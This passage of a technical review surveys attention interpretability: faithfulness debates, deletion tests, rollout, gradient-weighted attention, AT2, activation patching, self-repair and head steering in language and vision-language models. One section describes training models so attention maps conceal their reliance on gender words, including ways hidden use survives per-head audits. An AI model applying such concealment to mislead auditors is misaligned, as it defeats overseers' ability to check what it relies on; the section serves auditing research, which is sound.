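### Why the altered weights prove less than they seem to

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the second experiment. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights for each review separately. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces their weighted average to one number, so many different sets of weights can produce the same number. Finding such a set for each review doesn't show that any single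 model would produce all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

They proposed four tests. The first checks whether the model needs attention at all by fixing every weight to the same value. On news articles from the AG News collection, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. In such a case, altering the weights leaves the prediction unchanged because attention contributed little to it. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

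For the second test, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting values to see how much attention varies from that change alone. Attention was surprisingly stable on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but it varied a great deal on notes about patients without diabetes. This makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less remarkable.

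The third test trains a complete adversarial model on the whole dataset. It has to match the original model's predictions $\hat{y}$ while moving its attention weights $\alpha$ away from the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_{\text{adv}}, \hat{y}_{\text{orig}}) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_{\text{adv}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{orig}})$$

TVD is the distance between the two predictions, KL measures how far apart the attention weights are, and λ sets the balance between them. The result partly supports Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, an adversarial model matched the original's F1 score while its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.693. But pushing the weights further apart reduced the match between predictions more than the review-by-review search had suggested.

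For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
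| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three of the four datasets and were nearly tied for best on the fourth, anemia, where the adversarial weights were closer to the originals. Trained attention weights are therefore not arbitrary. However, this test measures whether the highlighted words are useful for predicting the label, and a word can be useful even if the original model did not rely on it.

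### Erasing the highest weights

Setting an attention weight to zero in a trained model is a more direct test of whether the output depends on it. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran this test on models that sort reviews and questions into five or ten classes. Many of these models attend first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith zeroed the highest weight in the final attention layer, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of zeroing a randomly chosen one.

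Of the two erasures, removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the model's decision, even though the sentence-level models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

Redundancy in the input explains some of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. So when erasing something doesn't change the output, the model may still have used it.

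To get around this, Serrano and Smith erased weights cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the model's decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer erasures. In every model that mixed context into its word vectors, ranking by gradient needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention weight did. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often did slightly better still. In models without this mixing, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better, which agrees with what Jain and Wallace found for their simple encoder.

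### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a developer could deliberately make attention misleading. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the training objective that grows with the total attention $m$ on those words:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

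One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. BERT reached 97.2 percent accuracy and gave gender words 13.9 percent of its attention, averaged over its 144 heads. Training with a penalty on attention to these words cut their share to below 0.001 percent, but accuracy stayed at 97.2 percent. A version trained without gender words reached only 95.0 percent, so the penalised model was evidently still using them. The gap was wider when the task was to identify a person's gender from pronouns, where the penalised BERT scored 99.9 percent, compared with 72.8 percent without the pronouns.

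An auditor might check each head separately instead of the average. Pruthi and colleagues anticipated this by penalising the head with the most attention on the forbidden words, which worked about as well as penalising the average. However, on a sentiment task, two smaller models lost much of their accuracy along with their attention to those words.

The smaller models hid information in two ways. Recurrent models copied it to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. A model that could not move information between words made the vectors for pronouns much longer, so that they contributed noticeably even with a tiny attention weight. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to zero after training, a recurrent model still identified gender correctly more than 99 percent of the time, while the model that could not move information fell to about 50 percent.

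### What carries over to large transformers

Apart from BERT, nearly all of these models were small recurrent classifiers with one or two attention layers, so their numbers don't apply directly to a language model with thousands of heads. But the problem of mixed positions also affects transformers, especially in their deeper layers.

Other results are less certain to transfer. Alternative weights are easy to find when a model outputs a single number, but harder to find when it chooses among many answers. Even in the 2019 experiments, shuffling the weights disturbed question answering on news articles more than it did classification. Serrano and Smith warned that their measure would work badly for language models, because almost any erasure might change the next word.

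Large transformers also pose a problem that the small classifiers didn't, because averaging attention over all heads mixes heads that retrieve relevant text with heads that put most of their weight on an attention sink.

### Three repairs

The simplest repair takes account of what a head copies. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) that analysts multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, measured after the value matrix and output projection:

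$$c_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert v_j W_O \rVert$$

Suppose a head attends to two positions, with invented numbers:

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Vector the head would write | (0.1, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Length of that vector | 0.1 | 5 |
| Weight times length | 0.09 | 0.5 |

A heatmap would show almost nothing but A, yet nearly all of the head's output, (0.39, 0.4), comes from B. Position A behaves like an attention sink. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, where separator markers and punctuation often had high weights and short vectors. The measure also shows the long pronoun vectors described above. But it doesn't account for direction, so if a second head wrote (−0.3, −0.4) at the same position and canceled B's contribution, both would still look important.

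Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, addresses mixing between layers. It averages the heads of each layer $l$ into one map $A^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent what the residual stream carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big), \qquad R^{(l)} = \tilde{A}^{(l)} R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

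If the earlier chain from "The" to "dog" to "barked" runs through a two-layer model with a weight of 0.8 at each step, rollout halves each weight to 0.4, and their product adds 0.16 to the link from "barked" back to "The". But rollout treats all heads as equally important and leaves out value vectors and feed-forward networks. It also gives the same map whichever next word the analyst wants to explain.

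Chefer and colleagues (2021) made the map specific to one output by using gradients. Let $y$ be the score of the answer to be explained and $G_h^{(l)}$ the gradient of $y$ with respect to the weights of head $h$. With $H$ heads per layer, and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the self-attention version is

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_h \max\!\big(0,\; G_h^{(l)} \odot A_h^{(l)}\big), \qquad R^{(l)} = R^{(l-1)} + \bar{A}^{(l)} R^{(l-1)}$$

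A weight of 0.9 with a gradient of zero now contributes nothing, while a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 2 contributes 0.4. The method is close to the product that worked best for Serrano and Smith, extended to many layers. It needs a backward pass through the model. It also sets negative products to zero, which hides heads that lowered the answer's score.

Using gradients raises the question of what attention adds. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that developers who want faithful scores for input words should use input saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose. One reason to still use attention weights is that they take less computation to obtain. Another is that they can be accurate if the analyst knows which heads to trust.

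### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method called AT2 that learns this from experiments on the model. It estimates how much a piece of the input $s$, such as a word or sentence, influenced a generated answer:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, \bar{a}_{lh}(s)$$

Here $\bar{a}_{lh}(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ is how much AT2 relies on that head. To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 altered versions of each of 2,000 examples, hiding each token with probability one half. They recorded the probability of the original answer given each version, then chose the coefficients that made the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate most closely with those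 probabilities.

In one of their examples, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. Its answer also listed the three field-goal distances. While the model wrote that list, head 4 in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the report, and head 22 in layer 6 attended to seemingly unrelated words. A plain average over all heads was highest for an apparently arbitrary token.

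Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They removed the five highest-scoring pieces of the input and measured how much the answer's probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. It performed about as well as a method that makes many removals for every answer and fits a new set of scores to the results. AT2's coefficients worked nearly as well when learned on general instructions as when learned on the task itself.

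The fitting takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. This addresses part of the objection based on saliency methods, at least for anyone who needs to explain many answers from the same model.

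AT2 defines influence as the effect of removing something, so redundant evidence can distort its results, as it can in a deletion test. A positive coefficient also doesn't prove that a head passed the information on, because the head's attention weights may only track what other heads are using. *WISH* (2026) applies head selection to vision-language models.

### Mixed results from vision-language models

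*AnswerMap* (2026) compared several kinds of map by deletion, using questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. For each map, it greyed out the 8 highest-scoring cells of an 8-by-8 grid over the image and gave the model the same question again. The questions came from TextVQA, a dataset about writing in pictures, and GQA, a dataset about objects and how they relate. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

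| Region deleted | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Raw attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer and colleagues) | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Occlusion, hiding one cell at a time | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| AnswerMap, showing the model one strip at a time | 53.4 | 22.4 |

Gradient weighting clearly helped, and rollout was hardly better than chance. Raw attention beat random cells on one dataset but not on the other. *AnswerMap* attributes raw attention's weakness to attention sinks, which hold much of the weight regardless of where the relevant object is. However, the comparison selected raw attention by layer rather than by head, so it didn't test the kind of selection that made AT2 work.

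The results also depend on the model. In a second test, *AnswerMap* had each model point at an object and checked whether the map ranked that spot above a random one. The best attention layer scored 0.38 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.63 in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, where 0.5 is chance. Faithfulness can also vary between inputs. According to *AnswerMap*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in many cases no single attended region was necessary for the answer.

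Results from other deletion tests vary just as widely. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) masked the 30 percent of image patches that received the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points across three model families. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a far larger effect for a model with a dedicated component for locating evidence. Masking the regions this component attended to cut accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7 percent.

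Training can make attention either more or less faithful. *CAMAL* (2026) trained image models to attend to the outlines of the relevant objects. These models lost confidence substantially faster than ordinary ones when the pixels with the most attention were removed.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) checked whether heatmaps for medical images matched the site of disease better than shifted or random boxes did, whether they agreed with radiologists' outlines, and whether hiding the highlighted patches changed the output. Every vision-language model tested failed at least one check, while classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three.

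A model may attend to the right part of its input without using the information there. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers often attended to the correct evidence in an image even when the model answered incorrectly.

### What each side has established

Critics have shown that a model can learn quite different attention weights and predict equally well, so a heatmap isn't a unique explanation of a prediction. They have also shown that weights become a worse guide to the original words once a network has combined information from different words. The most important finding for auditing is from Pruthi and colleagues, who showed that near-zero attention on a feature is no evidence that the model ignores it.

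The defenders have shown that trained weights carry information about which words matter, and that swapping in other weights one example at a time doesn't refute this. AT2 strengthens their case for language models because it uses attention weights alone to predict the effects of removing text, once ablations have shown which heads to rely on.

Neither side has shown that an unadjusted map from an arbitrary head or layer is faithful, and the vision-language results suggest that it often isn't. A developer who sees a high weight on a suspicious word should therefore delete the word and rerun the model. A developer who worries that a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a person's gender, should run the same test even when the weight is low.

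## Testing a head's role by changing it

To find out which heads carry the information behind an output, researchers change a head while the model is running and compare the model's output with the usual one. Deleting a word from the input shows only whether the output depends on that word. Researchers can remove the head's output, block part of its attention, replace its state with the one it had on another input, or force it to attend to a chosen position. These interventions test different things, so their results for the same head can disagree.

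### Ablation and attention knockout

Ablation tests whether a model needs a head. The researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the score of the correct answer, then runs it again while overwriting the head's output at every position, and compares the two scores. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation with the head's output on an unrelated text.

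The choice of replacement matters because part of a head's output may be the same on every text, and later layers may depend on that constant part. In the three-token example from the first section, the head's mixture for "barked" was (2.66, 0.58). Suppose its average over many texts is (2, 0.5). Zero ablation removes the whole vector, while mean ablation removes only the difference, (0.66, 0.08), which is specific to this sentence.

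Attention knockout is a narrower test that blocks a head's attention from chosen positions to chosen others and leaves the rest of the head working. It tests whether the model needs that head to carry information between those positions. The researcher sets the blocked scores to minus infinity before softmax, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. If we block "barked" from attending to "dog", the weights on "The" and "barked" rise to 0.269 and 0.731, and the mixture becomes (0, 1.73). The head no longer copies anything from "dog", but it now copies three times as much from the other two tokens, and either change could alter the model's answer.

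### Activation patching

Ablation and knockout can show that a head matters, but they don't show what information it carries. Activation patching can. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some of a model's activations, or internal states, with those saved from a run on a different input. Other researchers call it causal tracing or interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs:

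1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but copy in one activation from the source run at the same layer and position.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the city. If the answer doesn't change, the information may be elsewhere, or several components may have to change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one component at a time can miss. In its simplest idealised case, the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the components' states, and single patches can't detect any term that multiplies different components together. Such terms make up 30 percent of all terms with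 two components and 71.4 percent with five.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used patching to find out how the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B answers a question about a picture. Each picture was a strip of panels containing a shape and a letter, and the prompt asked, for example, for the letter inside the star. The source and target runs had different pictures and different questions. The team chose the letters so that the patched answer would reveal what the patch had carried:

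| What the patch carries | Answer in the patched run |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | The target run's usual letter |
| The finished answer | The source run's letter |
| The location of the answer | The letter in the target picture at the source run's location |
| The question | The letter in the target picture inside the shape the source run asked about |
| The layout of the picture | The letter in the target picture at the place where the requested shape sits in the source picture |

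In one experiment, researchers patched all 1,152 heads one by one on 200 pairs of runs to rank them, then used another 100 pairs to decide how many heads to keep. On 500 new pairs, copying the outputs of the 16 selected heads at the word for the shape transferred the location in 85.9 percent of pairs. Copying the outputs of 16 random heads from the same layers transferred it in at most 0.1 percent.

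The team then patched parts of heads. Copying only the queries of eight heads transferred the question in 81.0 percent of pairs. Giving eight heads the source picture's keys transferred the layout in 83.1 percent. Changing both the queries and the keys transferred the location in 95.0 percent. These heads therefore match the requested shape against the panels and pass on the position of the match.

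At the last token of the prompt, another 32 heads, which the team calls gaze heads, use this position to read the letter. Copying their queries transferred the location in 74.0 percent of pairs, while copying those of random heads never did. Heads that can change an answer are not always necessary for it, however. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads from attending to the image, the model still gave its usual answer 88.2 percent of the time, because information about the letter had also reached earlier tokens in the prompt. Blocking both routes cut this to 2.6 percent.

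### Self-repair

In that case, the second route was already active before anyone blocked the first. Removing a head can also make later components behave differently and compensate for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this self-repair for single heads in several language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

They began with a head's direct effect (DE), the amount that its own output adds to the correct token's score, or logit, when the model converts the final residual stream into scores. They then ablated the head, let the rest of the model react, and compared the change in the logit with the change in the direct effect:

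$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, ablating it should lower the logit by about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

On ordinary text, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

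Some of this is a side effect of normalisation. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

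Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no later component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation explains up to about 30 percent of self-repair on average, but they consider this figure rough.

Neurons in the feed-forward networks also contribute, because some of them normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Llama 7B on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. In over 40 percent of cases, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in a layer made up for 10 percent of that effect.

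Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a head is unimportant. A large effect is more informative, since the head mattered despite any repair. However, ablation can put a model into internal states that no real input would produce, and the model may then behave erratically. Zero ablation is the riskiest because it changes the length of the residual stream the most. Zero-ablating one head in the last layer of the small model Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head's direct effect was positive. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping $S$ fixed during the test.

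### Forcing a head to attend to a chosen word

Ablation can't show whether a model would do better if a head did more of something. To test this, researchers can raise the head's attention to a chosen word. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to do this for pronouns. The English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. The paper's test gives the model several translations that differ only in the pronoun. The model is correct if it assigns the highest probability to the right one.

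Let $J$ be the set of tokens that should receive attention from position $i$, and let $C$ be the total weight they should receive. The method replaces their scores with

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = \log\left(\frac{C}{|J|\,(1-C)} \sum_{k \notin J} e^{s_{ik}}\right) \quad \text{for } j \in J$$

and leaves all other scores alone. To give "dog" a weight of 0.99 in the three-token example, we add up the exponentials of the other two tokens, which gives 3.718, and multiply by 0.99/0.01, or 99. The new score for "dog" is the logarithm of 368, or 5.91, instead of 2. "The" and "barked" share the remaining 0.01 in the same ratio as before.

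The intervention distinguishes three senses in which a head might have a function. A head *attends* to a relation, such as the one between a pronoun and its noun, if its average attention weight on that relation is high. It is *necessary* if accuracy falls when $C$ is set to 0.01, and *beneficial* if accuracy rises when $C$ is set to 0.99. A fall in accuracy at 0.99 is harder to interpret, because the head may have stopped attending to something else that the model needed.

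In a small English-German model with six layers, setting the most responsive head's attention to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and setting it to 0.99 raised accuracy by more than 5 points. But a head's normal attention was often a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. Six cross-attention heads stood out for attending from the German pronoun to the English one, and only two of them affected accuracy when changed. An encoder head that paid little attention to the link between the English pronoun and its noun raised accuracy by up to 2 points when forced to attend to it.

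Testing every head in this way is too slow for larger models, which have thousands of combinations of heads and relations. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, use gradients to decide which combinations are worth testing. For each example, they compare the probability of the right pronoun with that of the most likely wrong one:

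$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{right}}\big)$$

If the right pronoun has a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.5, the loss is 0.2. If the right one is more probable, the loss is 0 and the example has no influence. A backward pass then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every attention weight in every head, which estimates how much the loss would fall if a head attended slightly more to a particular word.

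The gradients are unreliable for single examples and can even change sign as the weight increases, but averaging over a dataset removes much of the noise. Mąka and colleagues rank all combinations by their average gradient and then force the attention to 0.99 only for the top 3 percent. This cuts computation by more than 96 percent, which allowed them to cover 50 settings, each consisting of a model, a language pair and a linguistic phenomenon. They used four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

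In these models, too, a head's average attention was a poor guide to its usefulness. Head 9 in layer 14 of EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual language model, attends strongly from the German pronoun to the English one. Mąka and colleagues set this attention to eleven values from 0.01 to 0.99, and accuracy never changed by a statistically significant amount, so the head appears to be neither necessary nor beneficial. They suspect that other heads supply the same information, and self-repair could also hide its contribution. Other heads were useful in several ways. For example, forcing head 6 in layer 18 to attend to different relations improved results in more than one language pair and for more than one linguistic phenomenon.

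Training can target a beneficial head. Mąka and colleagues adjusted the query and key matrices of single heads in EuroLLM 1.7B so that they attended more to the chosen relation without intervention. The unmodified model chose the right pronoun 83.14 percent of the time. The table gives the gain in pronoun accuracy, in percentage points, from forcing each head's attention and from training the head. It also gives BLEU, a measure of overall translation quality, which was 21.41 before training.

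| Head | Attention from the German pronoun to | Gain when forced | Gain after training | BLEU after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 4 | The German noun | 2.84 | 2.72 | 21.33 |
| Layer 18, head 6 | The German noun | 3.00 | 2.25 | 21.19 |
| Layer 21, head 15 | The English pronoun | 3.58 | 1.00 | 21.39 |

Training one head kept almost all of the gain, but training another lost more than two thirds of it. General translation quality hardly changed. The method requires the analyst to know in advance which words the head should connect, and the model must make enough mistakes for an improvement to show.

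### Moving a computation to another prompt

Once researchers have found a head that a task depends on, they often describe it as performing part of the task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, argues that this requires more evidence than they usually provide, and separates four kinds:

- **Necessity:** ablating the head damages one kind of task more than others.
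- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's output what kind of task the prompt contains.
- **Same-prompt repair:** restoring the head's original output in the same prompt undoes the damage from ablation.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** copying the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

Quirke tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-7B on clock times, where the model has to add a period to a time in some prompts and subtract one in others. Zeroing a group of five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, cutting its probability to about 15 percent of the original value. The damage to any other kind of task was at most 0.486 nats. The task could also be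 decoded from the selected heads' outputs. For the most important head in the group, restoring its original output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6 percent.

To test whether the head causes the model to add, as this evidence might suggest, Quirke copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. But the corresponding increase was larger, at 1.338 nats, in a control where the source prompt asked for the same computation as the target. Unrelated answers in the same format also became more likely. The patch had carried general features of the prompt and nothing specific to addition.

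A patch might transfer the answer "4:30" without the operation that produced it. A second control, the same-answer control, tests for this by using a source prompt that has the same answer as the original source but requires a different computation. If both sources have the same effect, the patch probably transferred only the answer.

Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests but failed the fourth. In five cases, the patch had almost no effect or made the source answer less likely. In the other three, the controls had comparable effects.

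This doesn't rule out that heads sometimes carry a computation in portable form. The study ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of its 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per kind of task. It also lacked a positive control showing that its patches could override an explicit instruction in a real model. A known task vector raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite task.

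Cross-prompt transfer succeeded in the experiments with shapes and letters. The patch carried the location of an answer into a run with a different picture and a different question, while patching random heads had almost no effect. A location in a strip of panels may be easier to transfer than an arithmetic operation. In the picture task, each possible explanation also predicted a different letter, so a broad disturbance was unlikely to be mistaken for a transfer.

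### Comparing a head with random heads

Changing many heads at once can disrupt a model regardless of what those heads normally do, so researchers compare the effect with that of changing random heads. Two 2026 studies of image-reading heads each used only one random set for this comparison.

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. They selected the 100 heads whose attention from the last token of the prompt best followed the panel they asked about. When they steered these heads to a chosen panel, the model's answer described that panel 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent by chance.

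Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, asked eleven vision-language models to give the coordinates of a box around a described object. They selected heads by how strongly they attended from the generated tokens to the correct region, and called them visual retrieval heads. Masking the top 20 heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, put both approaches through the same tests on Qwen3-VL-8B. They varied three choices that the earlier studies had made differently:

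- The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the third panel?") or described an object ("Find the truck").
- The attention came from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question or from the generated answer.
- The images were either comics or photographs.

This gave 12 ways of finding visual heads, each producing a set of 100. When Kadir and Sonntag changed only which half of the data they used, two sets shared 96 to 99 heads. The median overlap was 84 heads when they changed the kind of image, 55 when they changed the type of question, and 49 when they changed the tokens that supplied the attention. Two teams could therefore both claim to have found a model's visual heads but agree on only about half of them.

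The masking test asked which of four options a photograph showed, and blocked the set's attention to the whole image. The masking score is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct option, minus the drop when the photograph was unrelated to the question. The steering test used a grid of four photographs. It added a large number $\beta$ to the attention scores for one region $r$ and subtracted it from those for the rest of the image:

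$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = \begin{cases} s_{ij} + \beta & \text{if } j \text{ is in } r \\ s_{ij} - \beta & \text{if } j \text{ is elsewhere in the image} \end{cases}$$

The steering score is the probability of the correct option when the heads attend to the correct photograph, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. For each of the 12 sets, Kadir and Sonntag drew 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the original set. The table gives the results for heads found with photographs. The random sets' average masking scores were all within 0.004 of zero.

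| Question | Attention from | Masking score | Steering score | Steering score, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | −0.002 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Position | Question | 0.036 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
| Position | Answer | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Object | Last token | −0.002 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
| Object | Question | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Object | Answer | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.084 |

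When masked, some sets of heads scored clearly higher than random heads. The strongest sets were found from attention at the question's tokens, using questions that described an object. The photograph set scored 0.126 and the comic set 0.116. Kadir and Sonntag compared each with 250 random sets, and the two scores were 19 and 17 standard deviations above the random average. Sets found from attention at the last token, as in the gaze-head study, did no better than random heads.

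Masking sets of attention-sink heads, text-reading heads, whole layers or up to 400 random heads gave scores of 0.025 or less, so general damage doesn't explain the masking result. The 100 heads with the most attention on image tokens scored −0.002, which shows that high attention to the image isn't enough to produce the effect. The strongest set also scored higher than all 20 random sets in two other Qwen models, though with smaller scores of 0.054 and 0.029.

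Steering did not distinguish any of the 12 sets of heads from random heads. Steering scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one random set could make almost any result look strong or weak.

The strength of the intervention probably explains much of this. Kadir and Sonntag used a $\beta$ of 10,000, the default in the gaze-head software. After softmax, this gives the chosen region nearly all of a head's attention, even if the head normally attends to text or to an attention sink. A hundred random heads then write image content they would not normally write, with unpredictable results. Masking disrupts a random head much less, because a head that rarely attends to the image loses little when the image is masked.

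Gentler interventions support this explanation. A $\beta$ of 3 multiplies the exponentials for the chosen region by about 20 and divides those for the rest of the image by the same factor, so a head's usual preferences still affect where it attends. In a pilot at this strength, the two sets with the best masking scores had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, while the random sets compared with them averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The pilot used only five random sets per comparison, so it isn't conclusive. Patching is gentler still, because it gives heads queries the model itself produced. When Gandikota and colleagues patched queries in the task with shapes and letters, the original 100 gaze heads moved the answer in 64.2 percent of pairs, and random heads did so in at most about 2 percent. The 32 heads the team had selected by patching moved it in 74.0 percent.

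Gaze heads therefore seem to guide what the model reads, even though it can often answer without them. In the masking test, blocking the strongest set had its full effect when applied only at the question and option tokens, and no effect when applied only at the last token. Earlier tokens may already hold the information needed for the answer before the model reaches the last token, as they did in the task with shapes and letters.

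The results for visual retrieval heads are more mixed. Park and colleagues found that attention from the generated answer identified the most important heads, but in the masking test such heads scored only 0.030 with comics and 0.010 with photographs, and the photograph score did not beat all the random sets. In another test, Kadir and Sonntag hid either the relevant photograph in a grid or a different one, and both sets of heads clearly beat 100 random sets. The difference may come from the task, since a model that writes the coordinates of a box may have to use the image while it answers, whereas one that picks a letter can do most of the processing while it reads the question.

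### A checklist for a claim about a head

- **Describe how the search worked.** Give the wording of the questions, the tokens whose attention was measured and the number of heads selected. Repeat the test with smaller and larger sets.
- **Use held-out data.** Rank the heads on one set of examples, choose how many to keep on a second and report the effect on a third.
- **Compare with many layer-matched random heads.** If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the selected heads, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. With 20 random sets it can't fall below 0.048, which is too high if the study tests 12 sets of heads. With 250, the minimum is 0.004.
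- **Include a same-answer control.** Before saying that a patch transfers a computation, try a source prompt that reaches the same answer by a different computation. Also try one that shares the target's computation but has different wording.
- **Measure effects on other tasks.** Ablate the head on unrelated prompts, and check general output quality after any change to its weights. A head that damages everything when removed may be important, but the damage doesn't show that it has the proposed role.

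## Translation as a test: attention compared with human word alignments

Translation provides an independent standard for where a head ought to attend, which the interventions in the previous section do not. A person who reads both languages can mark which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation, and an analyst can compare attention weights with those marks. This made translation the first task on which researchers checked attention against human judgement.

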